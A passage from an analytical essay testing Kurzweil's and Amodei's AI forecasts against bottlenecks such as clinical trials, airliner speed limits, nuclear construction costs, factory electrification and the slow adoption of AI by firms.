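Amodei reports that many biologists doubt AI's value because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Scannell made a similar objection in detail before Amodei's essay. He argues that an AI model needs training data that resemble the problem, and that the data are bad for the diseases that still lack good treatments. Laboratory tests that fail to identify good drugs can't supply reliable examples for a model to learn from. Better biological data would help, but collecting them is slow and expensive.

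Amodei replies to such doubts that he has in mind a virtual biologist who designs experiments and invents instruments. Such a system could produce the missing data, so he expects the obstacles to slow intelligence at first, but he thinks it will then find ways around many of them. For example, it might replace animal tests with better experiments on human cells, or improve the way trials are run. Scannell largely agrees with Amodei about the obstacle, and he also thinks that better laboratory models would make drug research far more productive. His objection is strong against AI as a tool for finding patterns in existing data, but weaker against a system that could do the laboratory work.

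On clinical trials, Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly

n = 16/d²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. With a weak effect of d = 0.1, each group needs 1,600 patients. With d = 0.5, it needs only 64.

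However well a drug works, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. The length of a trial is even harder to reduce. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in about nine months, but Pfizer's trial recorded the 170 infections it needed within months because the virus was spreading so fast. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait years for the untreated group to decline, even if the drug works perfectly.

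Researchers can sometimes use an early sign of success in place of the final outcome. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. A reliable early sign could save years, but researchers first have to show that it predicts what happens to patients, which usually takes long trials too. Amodei concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that people might double the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year window without yet being able to know it.

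His schedule assumes that developing a drug will take about one year in total, whereas clinical development alone now takes a median of ten. If trials stayed as they are, a medicine that entered them at the start of his ten-year period would reach patients only at the end. AI could then make a century of discoveries in a decade while patients waited much longer for most of the treatments. The forecast can't be tested yet, because the period begins only once the kind of AI he describes exists.

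Scannell also points to an economic obstacle that intelligence alone doesn't remove. A company can patent a molecule, but once its better disease model has led to a treatment that works in patients, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without having paid for the model. Companies therefore invest too much in new molecules and too little in finding out which ones will work. AI that makes molecules cheaper to design could worsen the imbalance, unless governments or charities pay for better disease models.

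## Airliner speed and nuclear power

Cheap gene sequencing did little to speed up medicine, but sequencing itself kept improving. Airliner speeds rose for about forty years and then leveled off, and the cost of nuclear power stations fell quickly until the late 1960s and then rose in most countries. These two cases raise the question of whether computing, Kurzweil's best example, is typical of technology or an exception.

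### Airliner speed since the 1920s

The table gives the official world air speed record at the end of each decade and the approximate cruising speed of a leading airliner at the time.

| Year | Speed record (km/h) | Airliner cruising speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 576 | 170 (Ford Trimotor) |
| 1939 | 755 | 300 (Douglas DC-3) |
| 1949 | 1,080 | 500 (Lockheed Constellation) |
| 1959 | 2,456 | 900 (Boeing 707) |
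| 1969 | 3,332 | 900 (Boeing 707) |
| 1979 | 3,530 | 900 (Boeing 747), 2,150 (Concorde) |
| 2026 | 3,530 | 900 (Boeing 787) |

Between 1929 and 1959, airliner cruising speeds doubled about every twelve and a half years. If that had continued, airliners would now fly at around 37,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

The obstacle to faster airliners is partly physical. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it becomes supersonic before the aircraft does. Shock waves then form over the wing and create wave drag. Swept-back wings delay this effect, but drag still climbs steeply from around Mach 0.85 (85 per cent of the speed of sound). Aircraft can fly faster than this, as the Bell X-1 rocket plane showed in 1947, but doing so takes a lot of fuel.

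In level flight lift equals weight, so the thrust an aircraft needs is

thrust = weight / (lift-to-drag ratio).

A cruising Boeing 747 has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, had a ratio of about 7.5 at twice the speed of sound, so it needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne. Its slim body also held only about 100 passengers. When full, it burned roughly 17 litres of fuel per passenger per 100 kilometres, compared with about 6 for an early 747 and less than 3 for the newest long-haul airliners.

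Passengers also gain less from each successive increase in speed. On a 6,000-kilometre flight, going from 450 to 900 km/h saves six hours and forty minutes. Doubling the speed again saves half as much and does not shorten the time spent at the airport.

### The sonic boom and Concorde

A supersonic aircraft trails a cone of compressed air, which people on the ground hear as a boom when it passes over them. The boom follows the aircraft as long as it flies faster than sound. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* cites a 1970 estimate that the boom covered a strip 40 to 60 miles wide.

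In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months to test whether Americans would get used to them. Popular Science reports that the share of residents who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 per cent, while the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 per cent. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land because, according to its report *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom.

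The ban confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes, but it doesn't fully explain why so few airlines bought the plane. Airlines had once held options on more than 70. Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs in January 1973, shortly before the ban became final and well before that autumn's oil crisis, though the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970. In the end only the state airlines of Britain and France flew Concorde, with seven aircraft each. The two governments had spent over a billion pounds on development, several times the original estimate. British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concorde flights, after the British government had written off most of the planes' cost and the airline had raised fares. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and nobody replaced it, even on the Atlantic routes where supersonic flight was legal.

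Physics made supersonic flight expensive and the ban shrank its market, so airlines put their money into cheaper flights instead. Fuel use per seat has fallen by well over half since the first jets. By that measure, aviation kept improving, though much more slowly than computing.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed the deadline and published a proposal in July 2026. Comments closed on 17 August, and the ban was still in force later that month (DLA Piper, 2026). In March, the House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim, which then went to the Senate, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over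 Land* (2026).

Under the proposal, aircraft could fly faster than sound over land if their sonic booms raised the pressure on the ground by less than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, eighteen times the limit. Pilots can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, which bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft in February 2025.

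Mach cutoff works only while the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound near the ground, about 1,225 km/h. In still air, that limit is roughly Mach 1.15 at cruising height, about 35 per cent faster than today's airliners. Flying at that speed would save a little over an hour on a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States, a useful but one-time gain.

For aircraft to fly faster over land, designers have to make the boom quieter. NASA's experimental X-59 has a long nose that keeps its shock waves from merging. It first flew supersonically in June 2026 and has reached Mach 1.53, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026), but NASA has yet to fly it over communities and ask people what they think of the sound. The FAA's proposal would not allow booms above the 0.11 limit, even quiet ones. The FAA also has to write noise rules for take-off and landing,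 and it doesn't expect a manufacturer to apply for approval of a new airliner based on this proposal alone.

### What nuclear power stations cost

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries and found that nuclear power costs fell rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then rose rapidly while construction stalled.

The largest collection of cost data is in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in the same seven countries. (This is Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, not William, who measured the cost of computing.) The paper gives "overnight" costs, which are what the plants would cost if workers could finish them in one night, so they leave out interest. The table shows roughly how the inflation-adjusted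 cost per kilowatt changed, by construction start date.

| Country | Construction began | Change in cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| United States, finished before 1979 | 1967–1972 | +190% |
| United States, finished after 1979 | 1968–1978 | +50% to +200% |
| West Germany | 1973–1983 | +200% |
| Japan | 1970–1980 | +100% |
| Japan | 1980–2007 | little change |
| France | 1971–1991 | +50% to +100% |
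| Canada | 1971–1986 | +60% |
| South Korea | 1972–1993 | −25% |
| South Korea | 1989–2008 | −13% |

Lovering and her co-authors conclude that nothing in nuclear technology itself makes its costs rise. Nordhaus goes further in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* and says the evidence of dramatic increases came entirely from the United States. He emphasises the delays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But the table shows that costs had nearly tripled among American reactors finished before the accident, and that West German costs tripled too. South Korea does show, however, that the increase was avoidable.

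In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accused the study of choosing its data selectively and including misleading figures for early demonstration reactors. Those reactors were small and experimental, so they make the early fall in costs look steeper. The critics also objected to the use of overnight costs, and this objection is strong. Suppose a builder spends 5 billion dollars evenly over the construction period and pays 8 per cent interest. If the work takes five years, the total is about 6.1 billion. If it takes twelve years, the total is about 8.4 billion, although the overnight cost is the same. Overnight figures therefore leave out much of the increase in cost in countries where construction slowed down.

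### Why American reactors became so expensive

The cost of a new American nuclear plant more than doubled each time total capacity doubled, even though engineers usually get better at building something the more of it they build. This finding comes from Van Doren's *Nuclear Power*, which summarizes research on the 107 plants of 1967 to 1978. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) did that research in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, breaking down the costs to find out what had gone wrong.

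Safety rules explain only part of the increase in cost. Regulators demanded more inspection and paperwork and sometimes changed requirements while a plant was under construction. But the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only some of that to safety.

Low productivity on building sites also pushed up costs. Crews installed less and less concrete and steel per hour, and at recent plants their productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Spending on things other than reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervision, caused more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

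Many American utilities also ordered their own versions of a plant from several competing suppliers, so builders had few chances to repeat a job. But repetition alone didn't help much. According to MIT News, one surprising finding was that later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first. The same reactor still needed different foundations and a new workforce at each site, and often had to meet newer rules.

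These causes are hard to separate because one produces another. If a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, workers may have to tear out finished pipes and wait for new drawings. An accountant would record that as low productivity, even though the rule change caused it.

South Korea avoided most of this. One state-owned utility repeatedly built the same few designs with experienced crews, a method that the Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* also credits for China's low costs. The Korean figures call for some caution because they come from the country's own nuclear industry. In 2012 and 2013 investigators also found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from weaker checks. But Korean firms have since built four large reactors in the United Arab Emirates for roughly 5,000 dollars per kilowatt, about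 a third of the cost of the two reactors that an American utility completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

The bottleneck in nuclear construction was thus mostly institutional and economic. No law of physics made the Georgia reactors cost more than the Korean ones. Yet countries that knew how Korea had built reactors for less did not get the same result, so an avoidable bottleneck can last for fifty years.

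### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Airliner speed followed an S-curve. The standard formula for such a curve, the logistic, assumes that growth depends both on the level already reached, X, and on how much room is left below a ceiling, M:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M), which gives X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Here α is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when X reaches half the ceiling M. While X is far below M, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exponential. The growth rate is 99 per cent of α when X is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, 90 per cent of α at 10 per cent of the ceiling, and half of α at the halfway point.

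The next table compares an exponential that starts at 1 with two logistic curves that begin almost identically but have different ceilings.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 6,210 |

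After six doublings the two logistic curves differ by about 5 per cent, which is less than the error in many historical figures. An observer then couldn't tell whether growth would stop at 1,000, at 10,000 or not at all. This is a problem both for anyone who extrapolates an exponential and for a critic who wants to say where the ceiling lies.

### Modis's critique

Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded the forecasting firm Growth Dynamics, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long and that every exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. He says Kurzweil laughs at people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper but does the same thing on logarithmic paper.

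To estimate how much growth is left, Modis starts from Kurzweil's remark that many trends are now at the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to look explosive. An exponential has no such point, since it grows by the same percentage everywhere, and the apparent knee moves with the scale of the graph. Modis therefore redefines the knee as the level at which a trend begins to have a serious effect on society. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) puts this level at roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the final ceiling, based on American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. If today's trends are at their knees, they can grow only another 7- to 14-fold, which is far too little for a singularity.

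Modis is right about the logic of exponentials, but his forecasts of limits have been poor. He expected the number of transistors per chip to increase at most eightfold after 2012. The largest graphics chip that year had 7 billion, and Nvidia has since put about 100 billion on one piece of silicon, a 14-fold increase. He wrote that internet use in the European Union should not rise much above 67 per cent of the population, and it is now over 90 per cent. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it has since averaged about 2.5 per cent a year, faster than in the dozen years before.

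Modis's treatment of population shows that the method fails because the ceiling depends on which years he includes. When he fits a logistic to twentieth-century data, he gets a ceiling of about 9 billion people. When he uses data since the time of Christ, he gets 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. Showing that a logistic fits better than an exponential doesn't prove much either, because a logistic with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential and so can always fit the data at least as well.

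Modis also argues that society regulates itself. He thinks nuclear power grew too fast in the 1970s compared with coal and oil before it, and that environmentalists were only society's means of slowing it down. This claim is hard to test, because he could say the same about any technology that met opposition. It also doesn't explain why costs tripled in West Germany and fell in South Korea.

### Kurzweil's first reply: one S-curve follows another

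Kurzweil accepts that every method follows an S-curve, but replies that a new method then takes over, as happened repeatedly in computing. Modis's best example, American oil production, supports Kurzweil. Production fell for most of the years from 1970 to 2008, as a logistic curve fitted to cumulative output would predict. Then drillers combined horizontal wells with fracking, which breaks up rock to release oil, and production more than doubled to a new record.

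Modis answers that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off, so each new method brings a smaller gain and lasts for a shorter time. He therefore takes shorter product lifetimes as a sign of exhaustion, whereas Kurzweil takes ever quicker changes of method as a sign of acceleration. Which interpretation is right depends on how much each new method adds. Progress is speeding up if the shorter steps still multiply performance as much as before, and running out if they add less and less.

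Concorde, the successor to the ordinary jet, arrived on time and more than doubled the speed of an airliner in a single step. It flew for 27 years but didn't replace ordinary jets, because most passengers preferred a cheap ticket. Kurzweil's pattern therefore requires both a new method that performs better and customers who want the improvement enough to pay for it. Modis expected demand for faster computers to dry up as demand for faster cars had. He has been wrong so far, because companies are buying all the computing power they can get for AI.

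### Kurzweil's second reply: the law concerns information

Kurzweil has a more direct answer to the airliner example. In an exchange published by Edge, he says that exponential growth applies specifically to the processing and movement of information. He argues that transport has reached the top of its S-curve, partly because better communication now serves many of the purposes of travel. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he likewise describes exponential growth in "information-based technologies".

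Cheap telephone calls and email have replaced some journeys, but people still want to travel. Airlines now carry more than ten times as many passengers a year as in 1970.

Kurzweil has also stated the law more broadly. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he writes that the history of technology shows that technological change in general is at least exponential. His examples there are computation, communication, brain scanning, miniaturisation and biotechnology. They do not include airliners, houses or power stations, which is why critics accuse him of choosing favourable cases.

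The milestones Kurzweil uses to show acceleration over billions of years do cover technology of every kind. The aeroplane and nuclear energy are both in the set that Modis compiled and Kurzweil used. Kurzweil counts the appearance of these inventions as evidence of acceleration, but under his narrower law, their failure to keep improving isn't evidence against him. The milestone lists are also less independent than they look. Modis says that one of his lists consisted of his own guesses and that he supplied the dates for another. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others.

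A commenter on LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* complains that Kurzweil illustrates the growth of solar power with the number of panels installed, when watts per dollar would be a better test. This is fair because subsidies can increase installations without any technical progress. But solar panels have also improved greatly by that measure, as their price per watt has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s. A solar panel is no more an information technology than a reactor is. The main difference is that factories make panels by the million, so manufacturers get far more practice than the builders of a few hundred reactors. Whether something is an information technology therefore doesn't predict very well how fast it will improve.

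If the law covers only information, airliners and reactors aren't counterexamples. But then the law alone doesn't predict a singularity, which is supposed to transform the physical world too. Kurzweil also has to show that gains in computing will spread to energy, transport and construction. He proposes nanotechnology as the way. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected that by the 2020s machines working at the scale of molecules would make almost any product from cheap materials and a digital design. Manufacturing would then improve as fast as software, but no such machines exist yet.

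Aircraft designers already use computer simulation. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, because it had simulated the rest. Computing power per dollar rose many thousandfold in between. The 787 burns much less fuel per passenger than the 767 but is only about 6 per cent faster, because wave drag still limits its speed however well engineers can simulate the wing.

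Nuclear power has more room for improvement than airliner speed because much of a reactor's cost comes from labour and poor organisation. Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest better materials and more automation, and cheap computing could help lower the cost if robots could do the work on a building site. Even then, builders would need a regulator's approval to change how they work, and each lesson would take years to learn if a plant takes years to finish. The problem matters for Kurzweil's forecast because the computers in it need power stations too.

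## Factory electrification and the spread of AI in firms

The electric motor took about forty years to make American factories much more productive, even though factory owners wanted it and could afford it. Concorde, by contrast, had too few customers, and builders of nuclear plants in most countries lost control of their costs. If AI takes as long to change other industries as the electric motor took to change factories, Kurzweil's gains in computing could exist for decades without transforming the physical world.

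In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, and 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

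### One big motor in place of the steam engine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if workers needed only a few of the machines, and one breakdown could stop the whole plant.

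The first factories to adopt electric power kept all of this and replaced only the engine. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor driving 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Other owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, partly because workers could switch off a group they weren't using. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so even a 25 per cent saving lowered that cost by less than 1 per cent.

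Factories gained far more from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less far. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery, so firms could build light, single-storey buildings. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers volunteered these figures at engineering meetings, where people with disappointing results had less reason to speak. Even so, the gain was many times what a factory could have saved by getting its energy free.

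### Why the gains took until the 1920s

By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to eventually replace group drive for nearly all large machines. Unit drive needed much more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But the old factories were a bigger obstacle. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners could not profitably scrap plants that still worked. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and good conditions for investment in the 1920s then let many firms build new plants around the motor. One shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

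The table's figures for the electric share of factory power come from Devine and from David and Wright. Its productivity figures also come from Devine, who took them from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
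| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electricity went from marginal to dominant in factories. Output per hour grew by only 1.2 per cent a year over that period, then by 5.6 per cent a year in the following decade. Forecasters could have learned very little about productivity from the number of factories with motors, because most early motors turned shafts rather than driving machines individually.

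According to David and Wright, annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity rose from less than 1 per cent to more than 5 per cent. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Electricity may not have been the only cause. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker, regardless of how their machines were powered. David and Wright credit the surge to electrification and the change in the labour market together, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the delayed effect of electric motors.

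### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes work, and national statistics largely miss what that work produces. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this can make a useful new technology look like a failure at first.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make goods worth 100 million dollars a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its operations around a new technology. Sales fall to 90 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although ten people are building something valuable. When they return to their normal work, the new methods let everyone produce 20 per cent more than before the redesign, and sales reach 120 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, while the real improvement is 20 per cent. On a graph, the dip followed by the steep rise looks like a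 J.

The 2018 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The official figures thus missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. This correction is substantial, but far too small to reveal a hidden acceleration of the kind Kurzweil describes. The effect of AI was small but growing at the time.

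The J-curve's early dip in productivity also occurs when firms waste money on a useless technology. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are therefore compatible with a later boom, but they aren't evidence for one.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to any business function, so the older figures aren't comparable with the newer ones (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

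Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the results under the wider question, which show the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent in early October. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that when the share was about 22 per cent, firms' plans implied a rise of another 3 points over six months. The share rose by nearly that much in ten weeks. The Bureau has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, and the 1 November figure of 25.0 per cent may reflect some confusion about the new wording.

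Since November 2025, the share of American firms using AI has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. At that rate, half would be using it by late 2029. New technologies usually spread faster in the middle of their S-curve than at the start, so this could happen sooner.

These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among firms with at least 250 employees, an average of about 41 per cent used AI over the six surveys to early October, by Willison's calculation.

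Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 per cent of their firms used AI. A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had completed its training programme found that 86 per cent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Ambitious owners who sign up for a business course are not typical, and firms differ in what they count as using AI.

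The surveys differ much less on how deeply firms use AI. In the Census study, 57 per cent of the firms that had adopted it used it in three or fewer business functions, and 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of it. Only 15 per cent of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected a productivity gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. That is less than half a per cent a year, so even the executives planning the investment don't expect gains like those of the 1920s. Most of these firms seem to have adopted AI without reorganising their work around it, much as early factories installed electric motors but kept their line shafts.

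### More code, but few more releases

Software firms have gone further than most in adopting AI, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools without the researchers being able to see it.

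The data cover three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of the tools at successive stages of the work.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
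| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers produced seventeen times as much code but only 30 per cent more releases. In a small-scale version of the bottleneck argument, Demirer and his co-authors suggest that releases rose less because people still have to review changes, test the product and decide when it is ready, and AI has sped up those steps much less.

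They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. A simplified version with a single stage shows how restrictive this is. Let X be the amount of code that arrives and H the human effort available to turn it into a product. If both matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

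With code (X) and human effort (H) both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. To get beyond that, the firm needs more human effort or a tool that takes over some of the reviewing. The measured gains at some stages are larger because the full model has several stages and the newer tools help at more than one of them.

The study also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch hasn't grown in any of the four. The data don't show whether this is because the extra apps are poor or because customers need time to find them.

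Counting releases probably understates the benefit, since a release may now contain more features than one did in 2022 and the study doesn't measure quality directly. The count also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. The comparison wasn't randomised, so developers who adopted AI may have been about to become busier anyway, although their activity before adoption showed no sign of it.

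The human limit isn't fixed either. Autocomplete raised software releases by about 10 per cent, and interactive agents added a further 20 per cent. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article on the study, Demirer says that firms still use workflows from before AI. He suggests smaller teams and more staff for the final stages of the work, a reorganisation similar to factories rearranging their machines after electrification.

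### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Researchers may improve the methods very quickly, but adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change.

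Part of their case is that ability on a test differs from usefulness in a job. A model can pass a bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Mistakes also do more harm in some settings than in others. Hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an independent study at one of them found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases. Developers often discover such failures only in real use, and they have to expand that use gradually where errors can kill people.

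This argument is stronger for medicine than for, say, advertising, where a bad result does little harm and a firm can try again the next day. It also assumes that AI remains a tool that people have to fit into their work.

### Faster than electricity?

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of Americans were using generative AI for work by November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power sixteen years after a factory first used one. An office worker needs only a browser to use AI, and some employees use it at firms that haven't formally adopted it.

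The comparison overstates AI's spread because it sets the share of people who use AI at all against the share of machinery that ran on electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply, citing 2024 estimates that generative AI took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, even though about 40 per cent of American adults had used it. The executives' 1.5 hours come to roughly 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* puts the spread of generative AI level with that of personal computers in the 1980s. But in that decade, Solow observed that the effects of computers did not show up in the productivity statistics.

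A more serious reply is that future AI may need much less reorganisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would soon work like a remote employee. A company would give it an account, access to documents and a list of tasks, as it would a new employee. The company already has managers, meetings and procedures for remote staff, so it would not have to invent new ones. Aschenbrenner thinks this could make adoption abrupt, because firms that had not redesigned their work for weaker AI could skip that step.

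The difference in costs makes his argument stronger than the history of electricity suggests. Replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little because energy was a small expense, while wages are a large one. If wages make up 60 per cent of a firm's costs, and AI does half the work at a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 27 per cent without any change in how the firm operates.

But that calculation assumes the AI does all the work, including the checking. The autonomous coding agents of 2026 come closest to Aschenbrenner's remote employee, and people still have to review their changes before merging them into a project. A manager who can hire a thousand such workers in an afternoon also has to decide what they should do and answer for their mistakes. Until AI can review work reliably too, a firm that adds AI workers will mostly increase the amount of work waiting for its human employees.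 If AI can do the reviewing, most of this objection disappears.

### How long a delay Kurzweil's dates allow

So far, slow adoption looks like it will delay AI's effects rather than limit them. The share of firms using AI is still rising, and the history of factories shows that businesses eventually reorganise when the gain is large enough. New firms also have no old layout to replace. Adoption would limit AI's effects only if some necessary human step could be neither sped up nor automated.

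Like any obstacle of fixed size, a constant lag only delays an exponential trend, so the question for Kurzweil is how long the lag lasts. It doesn't affect his forecast for 2029, because a machine can pass a Turing test without any company using it. Firms would then have sixteen years to adopt AI before the singularity he forecasts for 2045.

About 36 years passed between the first use of an electric motor in a factory and the start of the productivity surge in 1919. The same lag for AI would end in 2058 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in 2065 if counted from human-level AI in 2029. The lag was shorter for personal computers. IBM launched its first in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up around 1995, 14 years later. A lag of that length for AI would end in 2036 or 2043. AI would therefore meet Kurzweil's date for a transformed economy if it spread as quickly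 as the personal computer, but not if it spread as slowly as the motor.

Kurzweil has one way to avoid the problem of slow adoption. The feedback in his theory depends on the companies that build computers and AI, which are few and quick to use their own products. If they can keep improving AI by themselves, slow adoption elsewhere would hold them back mainly by leaving them less money for the next generation of machines.

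## Automation in the United States economy since 1950

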